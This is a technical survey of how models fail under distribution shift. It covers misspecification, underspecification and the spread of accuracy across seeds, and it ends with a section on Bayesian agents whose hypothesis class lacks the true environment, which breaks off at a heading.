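The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of deployment density to training density at its input. For deployment inputs between 0.9 and 1, this discards the nine-tenths of the training data outside that range. The best line becomes about 1.9x − 0.90, and its error on Q falls from 0.015 to less than a millionth. The correction requires knowing the inputs on Q, and it is useless at x = 3 because no training example has a positive weight.

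If the class contains the truth, weighting is unnecessary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data, which is least squares when the noise is Gaussian, is then the best possible method up to a constant factor, given enough data. Its excess risk on Q is of order

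Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) / n.

I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply examples from each distribution determine the parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number is large if predictions on Q depend on combinations of parameters that P barely determines. It can be finite even where the density ratio is infinite.

The curve y = x² shows what this means. Add noise of variance 1 to the training labels, fit polynomials by least squares, and predict at x = 3:

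| Class | Squared error at x = 3 with unlimited data | Extra squared error from a finite sample |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 38 | about 76/n |
| Quadratics | 0 | about 6,900/n |
| Polynomials up to degree 5 | 0 | about 6 billion/n |
| All continuous functions | any value | no limit |

With 10,000 examples, the quadratic's expected error is about 0.7, even though no training input was near 3. Ordinary least squares extrapolates well here because the class is small and contains the truth. The class of degree-5 polynomials also contains the truth, but bringing its error down to 1 would take six billion examples. As the class grows, the main source of error changes from misspecification to estimation error, which distance from the training data greatly magnifies, and then to selection error, which more data from P cannot reduce.

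Ge and colleagues argue that their result matters for modern practice because very large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) holds that very few statistical models are well specified. Even if large networks are approximately well specified, the theorem does not cover the underspecified case, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that P determines every parameter. They relax uniqueness in one example, where the parameter vectors β and −β fit equally well, but both vectors give the same prediction for every input, so it does not matter which one training returns.

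Ge and colleagues show that when the class lacks the truth, maximum likelihood can choose the wrong member of the class however much data it has, while weighted maximum likelihood finds the best member for Q if the density ratio is bounded above. In small samples, though, a few very large weights can make the weighted estimate unstable. Practitioners rarely know whether the class contains the truth, so *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proposes averaging models fitted with different amounts of weighting. If the class is misspecified, this procedure does as well as the best such average, given enough data. If the class is correct, a suitable penalty moves the average towards ordinary least squares.

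### A bound with joint error and discrepancy

For classification there is a bound that also holds when the labels change. Let a model's error be its share of wrong labels, and let h be the trained model. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any one member of the class can reach. The discrepancy is the largest value, over all members f of the class, of the rate at which h and f disagree on Q minus the rate at which they disagree on P. Then

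error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + λ + discrepancy.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states the bound in this form. It follows in three steps, where f* is the model that reaches the joint error:

1. Wherever h is wrong on Q, either f* is wrong too or h disagrees with f*. The error of h on Q is therefore at most the error of f* on Q plus their disagreement on Q.
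2. Their disagreement on Q is at most their disagreement on P plus the discrepancy, by definition.
3. On P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors on P.

The third step also connects discrepancy to underspecification. If h and another model each have an error of 1% on P, they disagree on at most 2% of P. Their disagreement on Q is therefore at most 2% plus the discrepancy, so a small discrepancy guarantees that other good fits behave much like h on Q. A large discrepancy does not prove that they behave differently, because the model responsible for it may fit P badly. The localized version described earlier considers only good fits for this reason.

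A developer can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ generally requires labels from Q. Even a small discrepancy limits only the disagreement between models, not their error. For example, the near-optimal lines agree at x = 3 but are all wrong there.

The bound is loose even without a shift. If the lowest error in the class is 10% and Q equals P, then λ is 20% and the discrepancy is zero. For a model that reaches the lowest error, the bound is 30%, three times the truth. Stavropoulos removes the first term, leaving

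error of h on Q ≤ λ + discrepancy + a small ε.

To get this, the learner has to look for a multiaccurate h instead of one with low error on P. Multiaccurate means that, on P, h disagrees with each member f of the class at most about as often as the true labels do. The rate at which h disagrees with f* on Q is then at most the error of f* on P plus the discrepancy and ε. Adding the error of f* on Q, as in step 1, gives the new bound.

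A model with a sharper guarantee can be less accurate. Suppose that 90% of labels are 1 whatever the input, and that the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". The "always 1" model has an error of 10% but is not multiaccurate, because it disagrees with "always 0" on every input, while the labels disagree with "always 0" on only 90% of inputs. A multiaccurate model predicts 1 at random 90% of the time and has an error of 18%. Without a shift, the guarantee is 20% for the multiaccurate model and 30% for "always 1". If the class contains a model with no errors on P, the first term was already zero, so the new bound is no sharper.

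Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that the classical bounds are usually vacuous for real networks. Their alternative trains a "critic", a linear classifier on the network's internal features, to agree with the network on training data and disagree with it on unlabelled data from Q. If the critic's discrepancy from the network is at least as large as that of the true labels, then the error on Q is at most the error on P plus the critic's discrepancy and a sampling term, with no joint error to estimate. In tests on image data, the bound almost always held and stayed informative for drops in accuracy as large as 70%.

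The critic in effect searches for another good fit under which the network would be badly wrong, so it directly addresses underspecification. It works less well against misspecification, because a critic confined to near-optimal lines would find almost no disagreement at x = 3, even though the truth is 6 away. The critic is also hard to train. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that the substitute losses used to train it need not lead to the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data.

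### Two causes of a large joint error

The joint error is large if the class is too limited to contain a model that does well on both distributions. It is also large if the right answers for the same inputs differ between P and Q, and then no class would help. An example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) can produce either case.

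Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half.

| Models and inputs | Joint error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside | 0 | The interval from −0.5 to 1.5 is right on both |
| Models that output 0 inside an interval and 1 outside | 0.5 | No such model is right on both |
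| Any models, after moving both sets of inputs to the range 0 to 1 | 1 | Every input has opposite labels on P and Q |

(For the middle row Zhao and colleagues give 1, but the model that outputs 0 between −1 and −0.5 has errors of 0 and 0.5.)

In the first row, training could still return the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which is perfect on P but wrong on half of Q. This failure is selection error. The joint error does not reflect it, but the discrepancy does, since its value for this model is 1, the highest possible. In the last row, the discrepancy is zero because the two input distributions are identical, yet a model that is perfect on P is wrong on all of Q.

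Some adaptation methods deliberately train a network's internal features to look the same on P and Q, which shrinks the discrepancy but can increase the joint error. This increase is sometimes unavoidable, because a model whose features have the same distribution on P and Q predicts each label as often on P as on Q. If 50% of the true labels are 1 on P and 90% on Q, its error rates on the two must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. When they trained such a network to transfer between collections of digit images with different label frequencies, its accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while its accuracy on the training collection kept improving.

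They also derive a bound that replaces λ with the distance between the labelling functions of P and Q. This distance does not depend on the model class and is zero under covariate shift, so it should distinguish conflicting labels from a poor class. But where P and Q share no inputs, it depends on how one extends each labelling function beyond its own data. In the example before the move, Zhao and colleagues get a distance of 0.5, although the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 labels every input from both P and Q correctly.

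### When the right answers conflict

Conflict cost, like joint error, can therefore come from a poor class or from conflicting labels. The structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe come from conflicting labels, and a version of their skin-cancer case shows why this cause is separate from a poor class. Suppose that half of all lesions are cancerous and that a lesion's appearance suggests the right diagnosis 80% of the time. In the training photographs, doctors have marked 95% of the cancerous lesions and 5% of the benign ones, independently of appearance. In deployment, no lesions are marked.

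The best predictor for the training distribution P ignores appearance and calls a lesion cancerous exactly when it has a mark. It is right 95% of the time on P. On the deployment distribution Q, it calls every lesion benign and is right half the time, while judging by appearance would be right 80% of the time. An unmarked lesion that looks cancerous has a 17% chance of being cancer on P and an 80% chance on Q, so the best answer for the same photograph is "benign" on P and "cancerous" on Q.

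The class can contain every function of marks and appearance, so it is not misspecified, and the best predictor for P is unique, so the problem is not underspecified either. More data from P only brings the learner closer to that predictor, which is the wrong rule for Q. The rule that attains the joint error calls marked lesions cancerous and judges unmarked ones by appearance. It is wrong 12.5% of the time on P and 20% on Q, which adds up to 32.5 points. Of these, 25 are unavoidable noise, since the lowest possible errors are 5% on P and 20% on Q. The other 7.5 come from the conflict between the best rules for P and Q.

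D'Amour and colleagues suggest comparing models trained with different random seeds. That test cannot distinguish the failure on the marked photographs from that of the straight line, because in both cases all well-trained models share the same defect. Enlarging the model class can distinguish them, because allowing quadratics removes the error at x = 3, while no larger class changes the best predictor for the marked photographs.

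To fix a conflict, developers need information from outside P about which features will stop working. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) gets it from pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. The method finds the directions in which the paired inputs' features differ most and removes them before fitting a predictor. On two image benchmarks, it raised mean accuracy on shifted data with each of the eight training objectives tested. Bai and colleagues note that removing features that help on P can reduce accuracy there, and that noisy pairs can make the method discard features that would have stayed useful.

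## How far apart are equally accurate models when the data change?

A trained model's selection error depends on the best model for Q in the near-optimal set. This set contains every model whose loss on P is close to the lowest. Nobody can search the whole set for a real network, but developers can sample from it by training the same network several times. If the resulting models are equally accurate on P but differ in accuracy on Q, at least some of them have selection error.

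### What a spread across seeds measures

D'Amour and colleagues made this idea into a test with three steps:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed.
2. Check that the models are about equally accurate on held-out examples from P.
3. Compare them on a stress test, a set of examples chosen to resemble Q or to reveal one particular habit.

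They then ask how large the differences are, whether accuracy on P predicts them, and whether chance could explain them.

The spread gives a lower bound on selection error. The best of k sampled models cannot be better on Q than the best model in the whole near-optimal set, so

selection error of a sampled model ≥ its risk on Q − the lowest risk on Q among the k models.

If models trained from five seeds have error rates of 20%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 30% on Q, the worst has a selection error of at least 10 points, and the average selection error is at least 5 points. The spread gives no upper bound, because a model that nobody trained might have an error rate of 5%. D'Amour and colleagues call the test a conservative indicator, since it covers only a small part of the near-optimal set.

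With a small test set, which model has the lowest error rate is partly luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checked whether the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on another. It scored them by the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change would alter the label. The correlation between the two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost dataset.

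Larger test sets remove this kind of luck but not the variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected standard deviations across seeds of 0.2 to 2.4 points from medical imaging studies and took one point as typical. With that standard deviation, if one model beats another by one point in a single run each, the paper's formula gives at least a 24% chance that the ranking is wrong, however large the test set.

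### Three simple cases

D'Amour and colleagues began with a standard epidemic model that has two unknown parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. They simulated an epidemic from this model, so the model class contained the truth, and fitted β and D to the early infections. At that stage almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine almost nothing except this difference.

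For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is about 1.5% for the first pair and 30% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which fit training produced. The early data do contain a little information about D, because the susceptible population shrinks slightly, so this case resembles the earlier example in which informative data exist but are extremely rare. Epidemiologists address the problem by using outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

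The next case is a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training sets only the second layer and returns the minimum-norm fit. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the risk in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow together. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same risk on P, but their predictions differ about as much as that risk allows. For either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its risk and hardly changes the other's. This is a worst case because the shift is tailored to one network's weights, and an ordinary change of camera or hospital may not resemble it.

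D'Amour and colleagues also tested real genetic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank on the British data barely predicted its rank on the non-British data (a correlation of 0.135). The scores that used the standard rule for choosing variants did no better than the others on the non-British data.

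### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network, 30 times from a single checkpoint pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs. They stress-tested both sets of models on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial distortions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

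| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varies between runs more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a normal curve, the best of 50 runs should be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5.4 points, above the average. The average run's selection error on pixelated images is therefore at least about 5 points. But pixelation lowers average accuracy by 56 points, so differences between seeds account for only about a tenth of the drop. BiT's 55.5% accuracy shows that pixelated images still contain much of the information a classifier needs.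 Most of ResNet-50's loss is therefore avoidable in principle, but the seed test does not show whether the loss that seed differences leave unexplained is conflict cost or a selection error shared by all 50 runs.

On ObjectNet, accuracy hardly varied, yet two runs of ResNet-50 labelled 51% of the images differently, compared with 25% of ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. Selection error depends on total risk, so two models that are wrong equally often have the same selection error even if they make different mistakes. Selection error between seeds can therefore be small even when underspecification is large.

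Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy on the distorted images, since the correlations were not distinguishable from zero. For BiT, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ObjectNet was a moderate 0.47.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar but less clear-cut variation in medical models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Ten networks for skin conditions seemed to differ more than chance would explain on one skin type (p = 0.03), but not on the three others tested.

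In their language experiment, they pretrained the model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to decide what a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers also tested the models on sentences that mention a profession, where the grammar alone gives the right answer, and measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

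### Speech and language models

A recent speech experiment found a much larger gap. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned parts of the speech transcription model Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout). The six word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out audiobooks, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

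The run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose a run by held-out error would have picked the worst one for volunteers' speech. That run's selection error is at least about 8.6 points, with a tolerance of only 0.04. Common Voice is also harder, and error rates tend to vary more on harder data. The standard deviation across seeds, relative to the average error rate, was 1.1% on clean audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult audiobooks and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains part of the increase in variation. With three seeds of a model four times as large, the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

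Some of this variation might be ordinary estimation error, which more data of the same kind would reduce. Ginjala and colleagues tested the effect of more data on a related measure, the differences in error rate between demographic groups. When they increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, these differences varied 1.37 times as much between seeds. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also increased the variation.

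Adding 500 hours of more varied audiobook recordings reduced the effect of the seed. The seed changed the group measures more than a large change in audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of recordings, but in only 6 with 960 hours. The larger training set was also more varied, and an experiment meant to separate the effects of size and variety was inconclusive. Still, the results fit the earlier two-feature example, where only training data in which the features differ can determine the weights.

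Pretraining looks steadier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used the same training text but different starting weights and data order. Benchmark scores were similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models. Both had spikes in their training loss, so they may be worse on P, in which case they are not evidence of underspecification.

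Individual answers varied more than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. Two models of the same size trained with different seeds typically scored about 0.5. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports the same kind of variation after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but pairs of models disagreed on 5% of the questions. These questions came from P, where models with 85% accuracy can make different mistakes.

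### Equal pretraining loss, unequal results

Language models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in how well they learn later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks. The third, the "lookup table", was a hypothetical model whose internal representation of a sentence was the list of correct word probabilities. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations.

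| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst results. Normal training kept improving accuracy on later tasks after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

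These differences do not fit the definition of selection error exactly. Any two models that reach the lowest possible loss make the same predictions on P, because both must give the correct probability for every word. In most of the experiments, the sentences in the later tasks also came from P. The models differ in how they compute their predictions, and this affects accuracy only when someone trains a new classifier on their internal representations. The difference counts as selection error only if we define risk on Q as the risk after this training.

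Liu and colleagues attribute the better results to flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They proved, under certain assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent drifts towards flatter solutions after reaching the minimum loss. In one comparison, the model that transferred badly was more than twice as sharp as the normal one. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence that language models trained to be flatter lost less of what they had learned in pretraining when they were fine-tuned.

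Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, obtained a similar effect with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on real text. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as code and mathematics, and each source has its own best setting of the weights. Their optimizer favours solutions where these settings are close together. On the largest model, it reached nearly the same pretraining loss as a standard optimizer, but the loss on other data was 0.012 lower and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved by up to 15%.

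In their simplified theory, the expected loss on a new source is the training loss plus aσ²/K, where a is the curvature of the loss, σ² is the spread of the best settings and K is the number of sources. Two solutions with the same training loss can differ on new data if they differ in σ². Because the extra term shrinks as K grows, the difference in this theory is a kind of estimation error, due to a limited sample of sources. The theory assumes that the new source comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

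In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay in pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks. Models pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on an unusually large amount of text, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks. This trade-off looks more like conflict cost than selection error, although a different training method might achieve both the low pretraining loss and the better reasoning results.

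### When accuracy on P predicts accuracy on Q

Models that are equally accurate on P are often nearly equally accurate on Q. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on pairs of datasets. They rescaled the accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For many pairs, a plot of rescaled accuracy on Q against rescaled accuracy on P was almost a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.997 for CIFAR-10 and a later re-creation of it, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

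Miller and colleagues explain the line with a model in which inputs from each of two classes form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. On Q, the distance between the centres is multiplied by α, the width of the clouds is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations lie between a centre and the classifier's boundary. The first two changes multiply this number by α/γ for every classifier. The random move changes it only by an amount of order 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, every classifier with 95% accuracy on P should have about 87.5% on Q.

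The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the models' weights. In the two-feature example, however, the shift reverses the feature whose weight the training data do not determine, so models with zero error on P can have very different errors on Q.

Equally accurate models on P can differ on Q even when the line fits very well, because R² compares the scatter around the line with the total variation, which is large when models range from poor to excellent. Suppose that R² is 0.99 and that accuracies on Q have a standard deviation of 0.8 after rescaling. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 2 percentage points for models near 80% accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared models within about 0.1 percentage points of each other on P, so the differences they found on Q reflect only this scatter and are compatible with a very good fit.

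For some shifts, accuracy on the new data did not follow a clear linear trend with accuracy on the original data. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. If all the architectures count as one class, the worst of these models has a selection error of about 45 points. The variation remained after averaging each architecture over ten runs, so the seed alone does not explain it. The linear fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) for CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise added, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

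Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can even reverse. Noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause models that are more accurate on P to be less accurate on Q. The theory of benign overfitting suggests that this happens because fitted label noise is harmless only in directions in which inputs hardly vary. Inputs from Q may vary in directions in which inputs from P do not, so noise that is harmless on P may cause errors on Q.

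### Forcing models to differ

Models trained from different seeds of one pipeline can all share a bias from the optimizer or the architecture, and comparing them with each other cannot reveal it. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) gives an example from a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block. Five ordinary networks did between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees worse on orientations absent from training. Five equivariant networks, whose outputs by design rotate with their inputs, did at most 0.3 degrees worse. The average avoidable loss of the ordinary networks would seem to be about 5 degrees if they were compared only with the best of them, but it is closer to 10 when they are compared with the equivariant networks.

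Researchers look for such shared preferences without designing a new architecture by training several models together and penalizing similarity between them. Agree to Disagree trains every model to fit the labelled data and each pair of models to disagree on unlabelled data from elsewhere. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes this method and extends it so that it doesn't need a separate unlabelled set. *DIVE* (2024) applies the idea to graphs, such as networks of atoms, by making each model rely on a different part of the graph.

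Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead penalize models for being sensitive to the same input changes. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that would not occur in natural images. Without it, the models can avoid the first penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels.

One test of the method used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. In each test set, only one picture still predicted the label, and the other three were random. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit.

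| Only informative picture | Ordinary training | Best model after forcing differences | Trained directly on this test's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 50% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 68.5% | 68.6% |

A model that reads only the house number is right about 92% of the time on the training distribution too, compared with more than 99% for one that reads the handwritten digit. The 42-point gap for house numbers is therefore selection error only if the near-optimal set has a generous tolerance of at least 7 or 8 points. For vehicles, the tolerance would have to be about 31 points, which is too large to call the model near-optimal. A network that could read all four pictures perfectly would remove this difficulty.

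On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of a trained network and retrained only its last layer, a linear classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy on the new hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across six seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers to differ, with some further refinement, the best reached 82.5% on average. The small variation across seeds would suggest a selection error close to zero, but the search found a classifier 14 points better that uses the same features. The full gap may be larger, because different features or a different penalty might give a better model.

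Teney and colleagues conclude from such results that accuracy on P cannot identify the best model for Q without further assumptions. Miller and colleagues found that it often can, but their models came from ordinary training and so probably share many inductive biases. Models that are forced to differ need not follow the same linear trend between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q.

Reaching 82.5% also requires labels from the new hospital to pick the best classifier, though a small number may be enough. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on that sample had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on all of the new hospital's images.

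## What do agent theorists prove about environments outside the hypothesis class?

Developers need labels from the deployment distribution Q to pick the best of several well-fitting models. An agent that keeps learning as it acts can collect such information itself, because it sees the results of its actions. Theorists who study such agents usually assume realizability, which here means that the environment (whatever determines the agent's observations and rewards) belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. This assumption is especially doubtful for an agent, because its environment contains the agent itself. Some theorists have therefore proved guarantees that don't require realizability. Most of these guarantees bound regret, the agent's total loss over time minus the total loss of a stated comparator, such as the best hypothesis in the class. An agent with low regret can still have a high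 loss if the comparator's loss is high.

### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent smaller than its environment can't store even one exact hypothesis about it. A complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent. Bayesian reasoning, however, starts with many possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the observations. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this setting by treating the environment as a computation that also runs the agent.

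The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described a further problem, self-reference, on the podcast AXRP. If an agent had a perfect prediction of its own next action, it could read the prediction and do the opposite. Kosoy also argued that an agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes any network of points and returns either always the size of the largest group in which all points are linked or always the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell which one the function returns by asking for its value on a network in which all n points are linked. The value is n under the first hypothesis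 and 1 under the second. Another participant accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and found it extremely implausible that a class could be specified by people, feasibly learned by an agent, and contain an exact description of the universe.

### What a grain of truth buys

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero, however small. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of hypothesis ν. A Bayesian agent predicts with the mixture ξ, which gives a sequence of observations x the probability

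ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses.

No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for every ν. The log loss of a forecaster is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms therefore gives

log loss of ξ ≤ log loss of ν + log(1/w(ν)).

If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million, the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits more than the loss from predicting with the true environment, however many predictions it makes. Its predictions cannot keep being wrong by a fixed amount, because the extra loss would eventually exceed 20 bits.

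David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that goes further. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, it requires the agent's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. The agent's probabilities for the whole future then converge to the true ones with probability 1. A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition.

However, as Gelb notes, the convergence covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. Two hypotheses can agree about the agent's usual actions and disagree about the others, just as two models can agree on P and differ on Q. A grain of truth therefore does not rule out underspecification.

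A grain of truth is also hard to arrange when the environment contains other learners. Suppose two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may lie outside H. If one player uses such a strategy, the other faces an environment outside its class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the best Bayesian responses to strategies in the class. They used reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely but cannot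 compute how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues regard the problem as solved, but Kosoy and Pathak, who ask for a class that is both general and natural, count the work as progress on an open problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the grain of truth a very powerful assumption, because it leads learning agents to predict themselves and each other consistently.

### Two coins that are not coins

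The inequality for mixtures holds for every ν and every sequence, whether or not the class contains the truth. Without a grain of truth, it bounds best-in-class regret, meaning regret against the best hypothesis in the class. Two examples from Gelb show how much the usefulness of this bound can vary.

An agent watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes they are independent, with an unknown bias. If it starts by treating all biases as equally likely, then after h heads in n flips it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. On any sequence of n flips, its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits for a million flips.

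Suppose first that heads and tails strictly alternate. The forecast converges to ½, which is the best forecast in the class. It misses the pattern but gives the correct share of heads in the next thousand flips.

Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run of heads, about two-thirds of all flips so far have been heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of about ⅔. The next run is all tails and is longer than the whole sequence so far. By the end of that run, the forecast has fallen to about ⅓, just before an even longer run of heads. The forecast keeps moving between these two values and never converges.

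The regret bound does not distinguish the two cases. The best fixed bias loses 1 bit per flip on the alternating sequence and between 0.92 and 1 bit per flip on the doubling one, and the agent does almost exactly as well as that bias on both. A bound on regret relative to the best hypothesis in the class limits estimation error, summed over time, but not approximation error. The approximation error is large in both cases because the rule "the opposite of the last flip" predicts the first sequence perfectly, and "the same as the last flip" makes only about 20 mistakes in a million flips of the second.

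Kosoy said in the interview that theorists can sometimes prove more about misspecified Bayesian agents if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run distribution. For example, the share of heads settles in the alternating sequence but not in the doubling one. Kosoy considers this assumption unrealistic.

### Good log loss, bad predictions

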